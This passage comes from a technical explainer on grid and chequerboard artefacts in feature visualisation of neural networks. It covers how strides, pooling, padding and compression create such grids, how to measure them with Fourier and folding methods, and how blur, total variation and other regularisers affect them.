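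*Fixed smooth convolutional layer* (2020) shows a grid of this kind in a small classifier with four strided layers. A uniform signal sent backwards through the second layer produced a grid. Putting a fixed averaging layer in front of the strided one removed the grid.

### Stride in a discriminator's first layer

The 2016 discriminator experiment by Odena and colleagues suggests that a grid in the gradient can also affect images that are not optimised pixel by pixel. The generator had no built-in tendency towards or against chequerboards, but its images showed strong period-2 artefacts, so the stride in the discriminator's first layer is the likely cause.

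The result fits the derivation well, because the period matches the stride and the grid in the gradient would push the generator's weights the same way on every image. Another possible explanation is that a stride-2 layer turns a pattern of period 2 into an even change in its output, so the discriminator may find the grid harder to detect and fail to penalise it. Both effects come from the stride, and the experiment does not separate them. The evidence is a comparison of sample images, and the researchers say that strided discriminators cause artefacts only in some cases.

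### Max pooling and average pooling

Some of the DeepDream artefacts looked less organised than a chequerboard, and Odena and colleagues attributed these to max pooling. A max pooling layer outputs the largest value in each window. If a 2×2 window contains 3, 7, 5 and 2, the output is 7, and a small change to any of the other values doesn't affect it. The position with the 7 therefore receives the whole gradient, and the other three receive none.

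In max pooling with 2×2 windows and stride 2, three positions in four get no gradient, just as with a 1×1 filter at stride 2, but the position that does get one depends on the image. If the largest value is at the upper left in one window and the lower right in the next, the gradient becomes a scatter of isolated points at irregular distances. The pattern is regular only where the largest value is in the same position in neighbouring windows. Where values increase to the right and downwards, for example, the lower-right value is always the largest, and the gradient forms a lattice with period 2. Gradient ascent may make the chosen positions persist, because raising the largest value in a window usually keeps it the largest.

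Average pooling gives every position in a 2×2 window a quarter of the gradient. A uniform gradient stays uniform, and a varying one turns into 2×2 blocks of equal values. With 3×3 windows and stride 2, however, neighbouring positions receive 4, 2, 2 and 1 contributions, so average pooling creates a grid even though its weights are equal.

### Measurements in full-sized classifiers

In *Saliency strikes back* (2024), Muzellec and colleagues measured how individual layers affect the gradient. They stopped the backward pass at successive layers and measured the balance of coarse and fine detail in the gradient at each one. They averaged the strength of each spatial frequency over all directions and fitted a straight line to the result. A steep downward slope means a smooth gradient, while a slope near zero means a lot of fine detail. Slopes from different blocks of a network are not comparable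 because the maps differ in size, so the useful comparison is between networks at the same layer.

Muzellec and colleagues compared three versions of ResNet50. A trained network and one with random weights had similar slopes throughout, with extra fine detail wherever the gradient had just passed back through a downsampling step. The layers within each block made little difference. A third version, with average pooling instead of max pooling, had much less fine detail, although some remained at the highest frequencies. The researchers suspect that striding caused what remained.

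The paper concludes that the fine detail comes mainly from max pooling. But according to its appendix, average pooling had also replaced strided convolutions in the third network, so either change could explain the smoother gradient. The comparison with random weights is stronger evidence because the two networks differ only in their weights. It shows that an untrained ResNet50 can put this much fine detail into the gradient.

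VGG16 has no strided convolutions, so its results are easier to attribute to pooling. Max pooling again added fine detail, and average pooling reduced it. The network with random weights had slightly more fine detail than the trained one, whose convolutions smoothed the gradient within each block. Muzellec and colleagues also changed the stride of the pooling layers in a trained VGG16. A stride of 1 gave less fine detail than strides of 2 and 4, which gave about the same amount. The fine detail therefore depends on skipping positions as well as on taking the maximum. These measurements don't show how regular the fine detail is, because a chequerboard and irregular noise can have the same slope.

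The researchers also tested whether the fine detail carries useful information. The gradient should predict how the response changes when the image changes slightly, according to

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

where ε is the change to the image and ∇f(x) is the gradient. Muzellec and colleagues removed more and more of the gradient's high frequencies and recorded how much the prediction error grew. Even after the heaviest filtering, which kept only the very lowest frequencies, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient. Replacing the gradient with zeros, noise or a shuffled copy of itself gave much larger errors. In ConvNeXt and ViT, the errors from zeros and shuffling were about ten times those of the most heavily filtered gradient.

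They infer that the high frequencies are mostly noise. This seems reasonable for explaining how a network responds to ordinary changes in a photograph, but it is less relevant to feature visualisation, where the optimiser moves the image along the gradient itself. For a small step along the gradient, each frequency adds to the response in proportion to the square of its strength in the gradient. Strong fine patterns therefore raise the response a lot, even if they predict little about the effect of other changes. Finding out whether the network relies on the favoured pixels requires a separate test.

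In 2024, Herdt and colleagues changed the backward pass of strided convolutions while keeping the weights and forward pass the same. At each strided layer after the first, they replaced the gradient with the average of four copies, shifted by 0 or 1 pixel along each axis. With stride 2, this averaging evens out the phase sums. It reduced the gradient's total variation, which measures how much neighbouring values differ, by 18.7% in ResNet34's hidden layers and 13.2% in ResNet50's. This suggests that the chequerboard is a noticeable but fairly small part of the gradient's roughness, although the averaging also removes other fine detail.

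Herdt and colleagues made maps of ResNet34 with DeepLift, which is related to the gradient method, and saw strong chequerboards in hidden layers but a smooth map at the input. A grid that arises deep in a network may therefore fade before it reaches the image. But a pattern too faint to see in a single map could still build up over many ascent steps.

### Grids in other architectures

Similar grids appear in other methods that trace a response back to the pixels. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017) attributed them to strides larger than 1 and removed them by running the backward pass with a stride of 1 and adjusting the size of each layer's input to match.

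Newer evidence comes from B-cos networks, whose entire computation for any one image reduces to a single set of pixel weights that serves as the explanation of the output. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports grids in the explanations from ResNet-type models and attributes them to downsampling. Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, found severe grids with ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. They replaced each stride-2 convolution with a stride-1 convolution and smoothed its output before discarding samples, and the grids disappeared. On pneumonia X-rays, the overlap between ResNet50's explanations and boxes marking the disease rose from 4.7% to about 10%.

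Arya and colleagues attribute the grid to aliasing in the forward pass. But the pixel weights also pass through the transposed filters, so uneven phase sums could produce the same grid without any aliasing. Smoothing before subsampling counters both causes, so their experiment cannot distinguish between them. It does show that downsampling still causes visible grids in explanations of a more recent architecture such as ConvNeXt.

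Vision transformers may have smoother gradients overall. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering out high frequencies improved explanations less for ViT than for convolutional networks, which they attribute to smoother gradients and the absence of max pooling and striding. But ViT's patch layer is also strided, and a grid with a period of 16 pixels has a main frequency of only 1/16 = 0.0625 cycles per pixel, so a measurement of high frequencies could largely miss it.

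Swin, a transformer that compares patches within local windows, may also add a grid to the gradient. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes fine texture in Swin's gradient maps that lines up with these windows, but reports it as an observation by eye. The paper also explains a coarser grid in heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's last feature map. That map has only 7×7 cells, so enlarging it to 224×224 pixels for display creates blocks 32 pixels wide. The gradient at the pixels does not contain these blocks.

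## Working out which patterns a network can produce and measuring them

A grid produced by a network's layers repeats at distances determined by their strides. An analyst can therefore list the possible periods before looking at an optimised input, and then measure whether any of them appear in it.

### Listing the possible periods

The procedure needs only a description of the layers:

1. List every layer between the image and the unit that has a stride greater than 1, including pooling layers.
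2. Multiply the strides in order, and write down the running product after each layer.
3. Treat each product as a possible period, in input pixels.

Take a unit in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, the 2012 network by Krizhevsky and colleagues. The first convolution has stride 4, and two pooling layers with stride 2 follow before the unit, so the possible periods are 4, 8 and 16. Layers after the unit don't count, because the gradient never passes through them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, give the cumulative stride of every layer in AlexNet and VGG-16. For a unit near the output, the full lists are:

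| Network | Strided layers, in order | Possible periods in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | convolution (4), three max pooling layers (2 each) | 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| VGG-16 | five max pooling layers (2 each) | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| ResNet50 | convolution (2), max pooling (2), three convolutions (2 each) | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| ConvNeXt | convolution (4), three convolutions (2 each) | 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| ViT-B/16 | patch layer (16) | 16 |

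The first two convolutional layers of VGG-16 come before any pooling, so their cumulative stride is 1. Striding therefore cannot explain any stripes that units in these layers produce.

The total stride of a network with branches is the product of the strides along a single path. ResNet50 has eight strided layers, but three of them are on shortcuts that run parallel to other strided layers, so multiplying all eight strides would give 256 instead of 32. According to *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), branch outputs line up only if every path has the same cumulative stride, so when they do line up, any complete path gives the right answer.

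A grid must repeat after the distance in the table, but it may repeat sooner. For example, with stride 4, phase sums of 1, 0, 1, 0 produce a period of 2. In ViT-B/16, a filter with stripes 4 pixels apart puts four stripes into each patch, and they can continue evenly into the next patch because 4 divides 16. The period of 4 then comes from the filter's weights, not the patch size.

A program can count the overlaps for a whole network. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, set every weight to 1 and backpropagated from the sum of the last convolutional layer's outputs, so that each pixel's gradient equalled the number of paths from that pixel to the output. In ResNets, the gradients formed a chequerboard because these networks combine 3×3 windows with a stride of 2. In VGG-19, whose pooling windows are 2×2, the gradients were even in the interior until the researchers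 enlarged the windows to 3×3. As with a single layer, a network with even overlap can still produce a grid.

### Borders, resizing and compression

Padding, resizing and image compression can all add lines or grids of their own, so it saves work to exclude them before measuring anything.

Most convolutional layers pad their input with a border of zeros so that the output map keeps its size. The jump from the zeros to the input's values acts as an edge. To expose the effect, Alsallakh and colleagues fed an image of zeros to a traffic-light detector and averaged the channels in each layer. The first map was uniform, but the second had a one-pixel line along each border. The lines grew thicker in later layers, and from the eighth layer they spread inwards. When the researchers filled the padding with mirrored values, most of the lines disappeared.

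The lines can differ from side to side. At a width of 224 pixels, the stride-2 layers in ResNets use the padding only at the left and top. A width of 225, or any other width that is one more than a multiple of 32, avoids this. Retraining at 225 pixels made the filters more symmetrical and raised ResNet50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%, so the uneven padding had also affected the learned weights. VGG-16 does not have this problem at 224 pixels because its pooling layers use no padding.

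These experiments looked at feature maps, but padding also changes how many windows reach the pixels near an edge, which affects the gradient. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels at each step and crops the extra border afterwards. For measurement, we can also cut 32 pixels from each side of a 224-pixel image. This removes a narrow frame but leaves a grid that fills the image visible in the central 160×160 pixels. Border effects from deep layers may reach further than 32 pixels.

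A pattern along the border may also be learned. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) compared filters' outputs along the edges of the map with their outputs in the centre. About 2% of the filters in three trained networks responded distinctively to the padding, though a slightly looser cut-off raised the count in ResNet50 from 81 to 193. In the examples they show, the border response vanished when they replaced the zero padding with reflected values. This test shows that a border pattern depends on the zeros, but not whether the unit learned to detect them, because the pattern would disappear either way.

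Resizing for display can change a pattern's period or create a new pattern. Suppose a web page shrinks the striped example from 224 pixels to 100. The 56 stripes would need 0.56 cycles per pixel, which is above the pixel grid's limit of 0.5. If the software drops pixels without smoothing first, the result is 44 false stripes. If it smooths first, the stripes vanish. Enlarging an image by a factor such as 2.5 can also make a regular pattern uneven, because some pixels become two pixels wide and others three.

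JPEG compression processes an image in separate 8×8 pixel blocks, and slight jumps at the block boundaries form a grid with period 8. Many JPEG files also store colour at half resolution, which makes the colour blocks 16 pixels wide. All four convolutional networks in the table can produce both periods, so a JPEG grid is easy to mistake for one from the layers. It is safest to measure the optimiser's output array at its original size. A PNG file of the same size is a good substitute, because it only rounds the values slightly.

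### The Fourier transform

The two-dimensional Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different spacings and directions. For an image I that is W pixels wide and H pixels high, after subtracting its average brightness, the transform is

F[u, v] = Σ I[x, y] · exp(−2πj · (u·x/W + v·y/H)), summed over all x and y

where j is the square root of −1. Each pair (u, v) is called a bin. It stands for a wave with u cycles across the image and v cycles down it, and |F[u, v]|² is the wave's power. A wave with u cycles across has a horizontal period of W/u pixels. At width 224, periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels therefore fall at bins 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7.

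Vertical stripes with period 4 produce a peak at (56, 0), and horizontal ones at (0, 56). A true chequerboard with period 2 produces a peak at (112, 112). A pattern with sharp edges also has power at multiples of its main bin, so a grid with period 16 can have peaks at 14, 28, 42, 56 and so on. A peak at 56 therefore indicates a period of 4 only if the lower bins in that series have no matching peaks.

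Transforming each colour channel separately is best, because red and green stripes can cancel in a greyscale copy. The image width should also be a multiple of the largest cumulative stride. In an image 225 pixels wide, stripes with period 4 complete 56.25 cycles, so their power spreads over several frequency bins. Cropping one column, to 224 pixels, fixes this.

To judge a peak, divide its power by the average power of the bins around it:

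R[u, v] = |F[u, v]|² / average of |F|² over nearby bins

Now give the running example some invented brightness values. Its columns average 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 in turn, and every pixel also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The stripes form a wave with amplitude a = 0.1. With N = 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels and noise of standard deviation σ, the expected ratio at (56, 0) is about

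N · a² / (4σ²) = 50,176 × 0.01 / 0.16 = 3,136

Even if the stripes had an amplitude of only 0.02, a tenth of the noise, the ratio would be about 125.

Listing the periods in advance matters when a peak is small. In pure noise, the chance that one particular bin exceeds ten times the average is about 1 in 22,000. A 224×224-pixel image has about 25,000 independent bins, so an analyst who searches them all should expect about one such peak by accident. Optimised inputs are not pure noise, so these odds are only a rough guide.

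### Folding the image

The second measurement cuts the image into cells of s × s pixels, stacks them and averages the stack:

M[p, q] = average of I[x, y] over all pixels with x mod s = p and y mod s = q

With s = 4, each of the 16 averages covers 56 × 56 = 3,136 pixels. Averaging reduces noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to about 0.004 but leaves anything that repeats every 4 pixels at full strength.

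The cell averages always differ a little by chance, and they differ more in larger cells, where each average covers fewer pixels. A fair comparison between periods has to allow for this:

Q(s) = N · D(s) / ((s² − 1) · V)

Here D(s) is the variance of the s² cell averages, and V is the variance of the pixels around their own cell average. Independent noise gives a Q of about 1 at every period. If s does not divide the width, we first crop the image to the nearest multiple. For the running example, with the same invented values, the expected results are:

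| Period s | Column averages within the cell | Q(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | about 1 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | about 1 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.50 | about 420 |
| 5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | about 1 |
| 8 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.50, then the same again | about 100 |

The flat results at periods 3 and 5 show that the image has a period of 4 and is not merely rough. Period 8 also gives a high Q because two stripes fit into each cell, so the period to report is the shortest one with a high Q.

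The row averages are all 0.50, which rules out uneven overlap alone as the cause, because that would make the rows vary too.

Folding and the Fourier transform are not independent evidence. When s divides both the width and the height, D(s) equals the total power at the bins for that period and its multiples, excluding the average brightness, divided by N². Folding is still useful because it shows the shape of the repeating cell and the position of the bright columns, which the power spectrum leaves out. Comparisons between repeated runs depend on that position.

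### Why general measures of roughness can miss a grid

Researchers often summarise fine detail with a single curve or number. *Saliency strikes back* averages over all directions, which suits comparing overall noise levels but dilutes a grid. Bins with the same spatial frequency lie on a circle. The circle through bin 56 contains about 350 bins, and the vertical stripes occupy only two of them, (56, 0) and its mirror image. In the example with an amplitude of 0.02, the stripes stand out 125-fold in power in their own bin but raise the circle's average strength by only about 7%. Fitting a straight line through the whole curve of these averages would hide the stripes almost completely.

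Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(I) = Σ ((I[x+1, y] − I[x, y])² + (I[x, y+1] − I[x, y])²)^(β/2), summed over all x and y

Mahendran and Vedaldi use it as a penalty, usually with β = 2. Herdt and colleagues first rescale each gradient map so that its overall strength doesn't affect the result. Neither version depends on where the differences occur. Compare these two rows:

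0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

0 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1

Both have six bright pixels and five changes of brightness, so their total variation is the same, but only the first has a period of 4. In a noisy image, the noise accounts for most of the total variation. With β = 2, the stripes of amplitude 0.02 would raise the total variation of the running example by about 0.25 per cent.

Penalising total variation can create a regular pattern. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed an image from a hidden layer, they found that setting the penalty's exponent, β, to 1 left isolated spikes at the sampled positions. Values of 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes but made the image blurrier. A lattice of dots in an optimised input is therefore a reason to check which penalty the program used.

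### Why a matching period proves little

Under the channel objective, a learned feature can also produce a clear peak at a predicted period. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* shows that a channel's neighbouring outputs correspond to image regions whose centres are one cumulative stride apart. Repeating the learned motif increases the objective, so the optimiser may draw a copy for each region.

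In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, each output depends on a region 99 pixels wide, and neighbouring regions start 16 pixels apart. If a unit there has learned to detect eyes about 30 pixels wide, copies 16 pixels apart would overlap, so the optimiser might place them 32 pixels apart, with a complete eye at the centre of every second output's region. Folding the image by 32 would then give a high Q, and the Fourier transform would have a peak at bin 7. The eyes would still be a learned feature, even though their spacing came from the layers.

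For a first-layer channel, copies of a motif and a grid in the gradient are equivalent, because overlapping copies of the filter leave only the phase sums. The period of 4 in the running example therefore cannot identify the filter.

A mismatch between a pattern's period and the network's strides is more informative than a match. AlexNet's strides cannot by themselves produce stripes with period 6, because 6 does not divide any of its cumulative strides. Such stripes must have another source, and a learned feature is a reasonable candidate once resizing and the other outside causes have been ruled out.

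### Optimising a single position

Switching from the channel objective to a single-position objective removes the reward for repeating the motif. The optimiser then has to excite only one output and can change only the pixels in that output's region.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a first-layer unit. Of the two invented 11×11 filters from earlier, one is tuned to a broad vertical edge and the other to stripes 4 pixels apart, but under the channel objective both produce vertical stripes with period 4. With a single output, nothing overlaps and the gradient is the filter itself. The edge filter now produces one dark band and one bright band, each 5 pixels wide, with a neutral column between them, while the stripe filter still produces stripes 4 pixels apart, so the two units can be told apart.

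Deeper units are harder to interpret. In the imaginary eye detector, a single eye should replace the repeated eyes, which would show that the repetition came from the channel objective. But the gradient still passes through every strided layer below the unit, and the lower layers still have many outputs within the 99-pixel region. Any stripes with period 4 that remain in that region could be either a learned feature or a grid from the first layer, but not copies made for neighbouring outputs of the unit.

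The smaller region also makes the measurements less sensitive. A 96×96 crop fits inside the 99-pixel region and holds 24 stripes of period 4, so the peak moves to bin 24. With the invented brightness values used above, the expected ratio falls from 3,136 to 576, which is still easy to detect. The area that influences the unit may be smaller still. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from a small central patch of a layer's outputs, the affected area was sometimes much smaller than the area calculated from the layer sizes. The crop should therefore cover only the part that the optimiser visibly changed.

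## What blurring the image can and cannot show

Most feature visualisation programs suppress fine detail during optimisation, and blurring the image is one of the simplest ways to do it. How much a blur weakens a pattern depends on the pattern's period, and a learned feature can have the same period as an artefact. A grid's disappearance under blur therefore doesn't show that it was an artefact of the layers.

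### Blurring the image at every step

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights follow a bell curve whose width, σ, we measure in pixels. The blur leaves a wave's period and position alone and multiplies its amplitude by

m = exp(−2π²σ² / P²)

where P is the period. With σ = 1, about 0.7% of a period-2 pattern survives, 29% of period 4, 73% of period 8 and 93% of period 16. These figures are for stripes. A true chequerboard varies along both axes, so the factor applies twice, and only about 0.005% of a period-2 chequerboard survives.

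*Feature Visualization* credits Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune with introducing image blurring in 2015. In this method, the program blurs the image after every optimisation step, so the losses compound while the gradient keeps adding to the pattern. If the gradient pushes a wave's amplitude a up by the same amount, ηg, at each step, then

a ← m · (a + ηg)

A pattern's amplitude stops growing when each blur removes as much as the gradient step adds. This happens at a = ηg · m / (1 − m), where ηg is the amplitude one step adds and m is the fraction a blur keeps. With σ = 1, a period-4 pattern settles at 0.41 times ηg, and a period-16 pattern at 12.5 times. If the two patterns start equally strong, a single blur leaves the period-16 pattern about three times as strong as the other, but blurring after every step leaves it 30 times as strong.

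The amplitude would settle at the same value if the program subtracted a penalty of ½ · c · a² from the objective, with c = (1/m − 1)/η. Olah and colleagues also describe blurring as a frequency-dependent penalty on squared amplitudes. Blurring the image therefore changes the objective, even though the code contains no penalty.

### Penalising total variation

Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced total variation as an explicit penalty in 2015. The program subtracts λ · TV(I) from the unit's response, where λ is the penalty's weight. The exponent β in TV determines how much sharp changes add to the penalty.

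With β = 2, the total variation penalty on stripes is proportional to 4 · sin²(π/P) · a². The factor in front of a² is 4 for period 2, 2 for period 4, 0.59 for period 8 and 0.15 for period 16. Squared total variation therefore also penalises high frequencies more than low ones, but the difference is smaller than with the blur. It penalises period 4 about 13 times as heavily as period 16, whereas the ratio for repeated blurring with σ = 1 is 30.

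The isolated spikes in Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 reconstructions arise because, with β = 1, a sharp change in brightness is penalised no more than a gradual one. If brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row, the penalty is 1 whether it rises in one jump or in ten steps of 0.1. In two dimensions, the penalty for a bright patch depends mainly on its perimeter, so a single bright pixel has a penalty of 3.4 and a 5×5 square of the same brightness has a penalty of 19.4. If the image must reach a certain brightness only at the positions the network samples, the penalty is lowest when there is a narrow spike at each of them. In a strided layer those positions form a lattice, so the penalty could produce a regular array of dots whose spacing comes from the stride.

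A larger exponent penalises sudden jumps more than gradual changes of the same total size. The penalty for the single jump is still 1, but the penalty for the ten small steps is only 0.32 with β = 1.5 and 0.1 with β = 2. The optimiser then spreads the change over several pixels, which removes the spikes and blurs the image.

### Slowing down fine detail in the gradient

Øygard (2015) blurred the gradient instead of the image:

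I ← I + η · blur(∂f/∂I)

Blurring the gradient reduces how much each step adds to a fine pattern, but it removes nothing that is already in the image. If the gradient g for a pattern stays constant, the pattern grows by m · ηg at every step, with no built-in limit. Here η is the step size and m is the fraction of the pattern's gradient that remains after blurring. Mordvintsev (2016) split the gradient into frequency bands, from coarse to fine, and rescaled them so that the fine bands could not dominate.

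Szokalski and Modrzejewski used two methods of this type in 2026. The first, a frequency filter, divides each component of the gradient by its frequency, so a period-4 wave keeps a quarter as much of its gradient as a period-16 wave. The second blurs the gradient strongly at first and less as the run goes on, which settles the coarse layout before fine detail forms. The frequency filter improved or matched the result in nearly every comparison, though one channel's image lost colour detail.

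Optimising in a frequency-scaled Fourier basis builds the slowdown into the way the program stores the image. Instead of pixels, it adjusts a set of numbers z, one complex number for each wave, and computes the image as

I = F⁻¹(w · z)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and w is a fixed scale, larger for coarse waves. If w is proportional to the period, the same change in z alters a period-16 wave four times as much as a period-4 wave. In plain gradient ascent, the gradient with respect to z contains w as well, so the ratio becomes 16. The standard 2017 recipe uses Adam, an optimiser that gives all the numbers steps of similar size, so the ratio would stay nearer 4. This rescaling is called preconditioning. Olah and colleagues also corrected for the usual correlation between red, green and blue, and found that images developed faster and looked much better.

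### Fixing the magnitude spectrum

Preconditioning worked less well on later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues applied the 2017 method to a vision transformer in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) and averaged the spectra of the resulting images for 1,000 classes. The images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs, an excess the researchers had not seen with older networks such as VGG.

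Their alternative, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude r, which is its strength, from its phase φ, which is its position:

I = F⁻¹(r · exp(jφ))

The program fixes r at the average for a large set of photographs and optimises only the phase, φ, so the image can never contain more fine detail in total than an average photograph. There is also no penalty weight to adjust. Fel and colleagues chose this split because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

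With MACO, the measurements of regular patterns are useless because they give the same result for every unit, unless the software alters the image after the inverse transform. The height of a Fourier peak depends only on r, and so does the variance of the cell averages when the cell size divides the image's width and height. The optimiser can still align the phases to concentrate fine stripes in one part of the image, but it cannot strengthen a wave that covers the whole image.

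The fixed spectrum also forces texture into the image. The visualisation of a unit that responds best to an evenly coloured surface would still have as much fine detail as a typical photograph. Fel and colleagues fade out unimportant areas, which they identify as the parts of the image where the gradient was weak throughout the run.

Later results for MACO are mixed. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that both MACO and the Fourier method produced highly repetitive images for classes in ResNet50 and a large vision transformer. Fixing the amount of fine detail evidently does not stop the optimiser from repeating a motif.

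### Changing the objective or only the path

In theory, the methods fall into three groups. Blurring the image and penalising total variation change the objective, so a different image scores highest. MACO keeps the unit's response as the objective but restricts which images the program can produce. Blurring or normalising the gradient and optimising in a Fourier basis change only the path the optimisation takes, because every image is still available and has the same score. For example, the gradient is zero at a maximum and stays zero when blurred, so the optimisation can still stop there.

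The next table shows how much this matters for a steady push over 2,560 steps, the length of the standard recipe. Amplitudes are multiples of one step's push, and without regularisation they would reach 2,560 at every period.

| Period in pixels | Survives one blur (σ = 1) | Image blurred at every step | Gradient blurred at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.007 | 18 |
| 4 | 29% | 0.41 | 750 |
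| 8 | 73% | 2.8 | 1,900 |
| 16 | 93% | 12.5 | 2,400 |

Blurring the image keeps the period-4 pattern at 0.41 however long the run lasts, whereas blurring the gradient only slows the pattern's growth, so that it takes 3.4 times as many steps to reach its unblurred strength.

Researchers disagree about whether the path methods leave the result unchanged. An objective like this has many local maxima, and a different path can lead to a different one. Zhu and Cangelosi say that working in the frequency domain may change which starting images lead to which maximum. Runs also stop long before they converge. In the table, the period-2 pattern has reached less than 1% of its unregularised strength by the last step, so a viewer would see little difference between a pattern that grows slowly and one that the method prevents.

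In 2017, Olah and colleagues could not settle whether preconditioning only speeds up gradient ascent or also limits high frequencies. Their runs kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggested that ordinary gradient ascent was slow but might eventually reach the same result. But when they switched off every other regulariser, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. The excess of fine detail that Fel and colleagues found in the vision transformer favours the speed explanation, because a true limit on high frequencies should have held in that network too.

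The classification of image blurring is also disputed. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) separates penalties, such as total variation, from operators that the program applies to the image at each step, such as a Gaussian blur. This describes the code fairly, but the calculation above shows that the blur has the same effect as a penalty once the pattern has settled.

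According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), an advantage of working on the gradient is that high frequencies can still appear if the gradient consistently promotes them. This helps keep real edges, but it doesn't help exclude architectural artefacts, because strided layers push the same pixels at every step unless the program shifts the image.

### Blur sorts patterns by fineness

Blurring does not always remove artefacts and keep learned features. For example, a unit in one network might have learned to detect woven cloth with threads 4 pixels apart, while the optimised input for a unit in another network might contain a 16-pixel grid that comes entirely from that network's cumulative stride. A blur with σ = 1 would remove 71% of the weave and 7% of the grid.

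Blurring also weakens real edges. A bilateral filter preserves them better because it mainly averages neighbouring pixels of similar brightness. However, it would also preserve high-contrast stripes. The patterns it removes depend on contrast as well as fineness, so it still cannot show whether a pattern is learned or an artefact of the architecture.

### Measuring the striped example at several blur strengths

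Blur is more useful as a series of measurements than as a single clean-up step:

1. Choose the blur strengths before looking at any results, and keep the random seed and all other settings the same.
2. Blur the finished image at each strength, measure the pattern's amplitude, and compare the loss with the calculated value of m.
3. Run the optimisation again with the blur applied at every step, and compare the amplitudes with m / (1 − m).
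4. Record the unit's activation for every image.

The amplitude has to be calculated directly from the transform, as a = 2 · |F[u, v]| / N, where N is the number of pixels. The ratio between a peak and its neighbours is no use here because blurring a finished image weakens both by almost the same factor. In the running example, with its invented noise, a blur with σ = 1 removes 71% of the stripes' amplitude, but the ratio stays near 3,136 and the folding score Q stays high, going from 420 to about 450.

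For stripes of period 4 with an amplitude of 0.1, the calculated values are:

| Blur σ in pixels | Share of the stripes left in the finished image | Amplitude left | Settling amplitude when blurring at every step, in pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.100 | no limit from the blur |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.073 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.029 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 6% | 0.006 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.0007 | 0.007 |

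Measurements on the finished image should match the second column whatever produced the stripes, so this step checks the period and the software. The filter can cause small differences. A bell curve with σ = 1, sampled at whole pixels, lets through about 1.4% of a period-2 pattern, which is twice the value from the formula. At period 4, the sampled filter and the formula agree closely.

The last column assumes that the gradient pushes with constant strength, and the repeated runs can test this. On that assumption, going from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1 should cut the stripes to about 15% of their previous amplitude. If they fell only to 50%, the gradient must have pushed harder as they weakened. This result would fit both explanations, because a unit that detects stripes might produce a stronger gradient when the stripes are faint, and so might a network in which the blur changes which windows pass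 a gradient back.

The two invented first-layer filters from earlier, one tuned to a broad edge and the other to stripes 4 pixels apart, show how little the series can reveal about a unit. Each filter's gradient is constant before negative totals are set to zero, so both sets of stripes follow the table exactly. The stripe filter's pattern is three times as strong at every blur strength, but both patterns lose the same percentage. The activation doesn't distinguish the filters either, because the stripes' contribution to each filter's output falls to 29% when the finished image is blurred with σ = 1.

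The activation can be more informative in deeper units. Suppose a unit's response falls from 40 on the finished image to 38 after a blur with σ = 2. The blur leaves less than 1% of the stripes, so the unit probably does not depend on them much. A fall from 40 to 10 would be harder to interpret, because the same blur also removes 71% of any period-8 detail and 27% of any period-16 detail. Removing only the stripes' frequency gives a cleaner test.

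Blurring the striped example can confirm the period of the stripes and show how strongly the gradient restores them, but it cannot show whether they come from training or from the first layer's stride.

### Regularisers in studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still rely on the older methods, usually several at once. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) visualised ResNet-18 features with a penalty on large pixel values and total variation of exponent 1, the version that can leave spikes. Zhu and Cangelosi optimised in a Fourier basis, and *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) combined such a basis with squared total variation, including diagonal neighbours, at a weight of 0.01. Görgün and colleagues replaced the usual objective. They adjusted the image until its activations in several layers had the same distribution as those of real images that excite the unit, and used total variation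 only to clean up the result.

| Study | Frequency-based methods | Other constraints |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* | frequency-scaled Fourier basis, total variation with β = 2 | colour correction |
| Görgün and colleagues | total variation | matching to real images, penalty on large pixel values |
| Flovik | total variation with β = 1 | penalty on large pixel values, random shifts, scaling and rotation |
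| Szokalski and Modrzejewski, raw channels | frequency filter and fading blur on the gradient, total variation of absolute differences | plausible starting image, range penalty, random shifts, scaling and rotation |
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski, sparse autoencoder features | frequency filter on the gradient | as for raw channels, plus a penalty on unusual averages and spreads |

With so many constraints in one program, the absence of a grid in a published image is weak evidence about the network. Matching to real images discourages repeated patterns unless they also occur in the reference images. A learned mesh should therefore remain if those images show meshes, and an artefact might remain for the same reason.

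### Tuning until the image looks right

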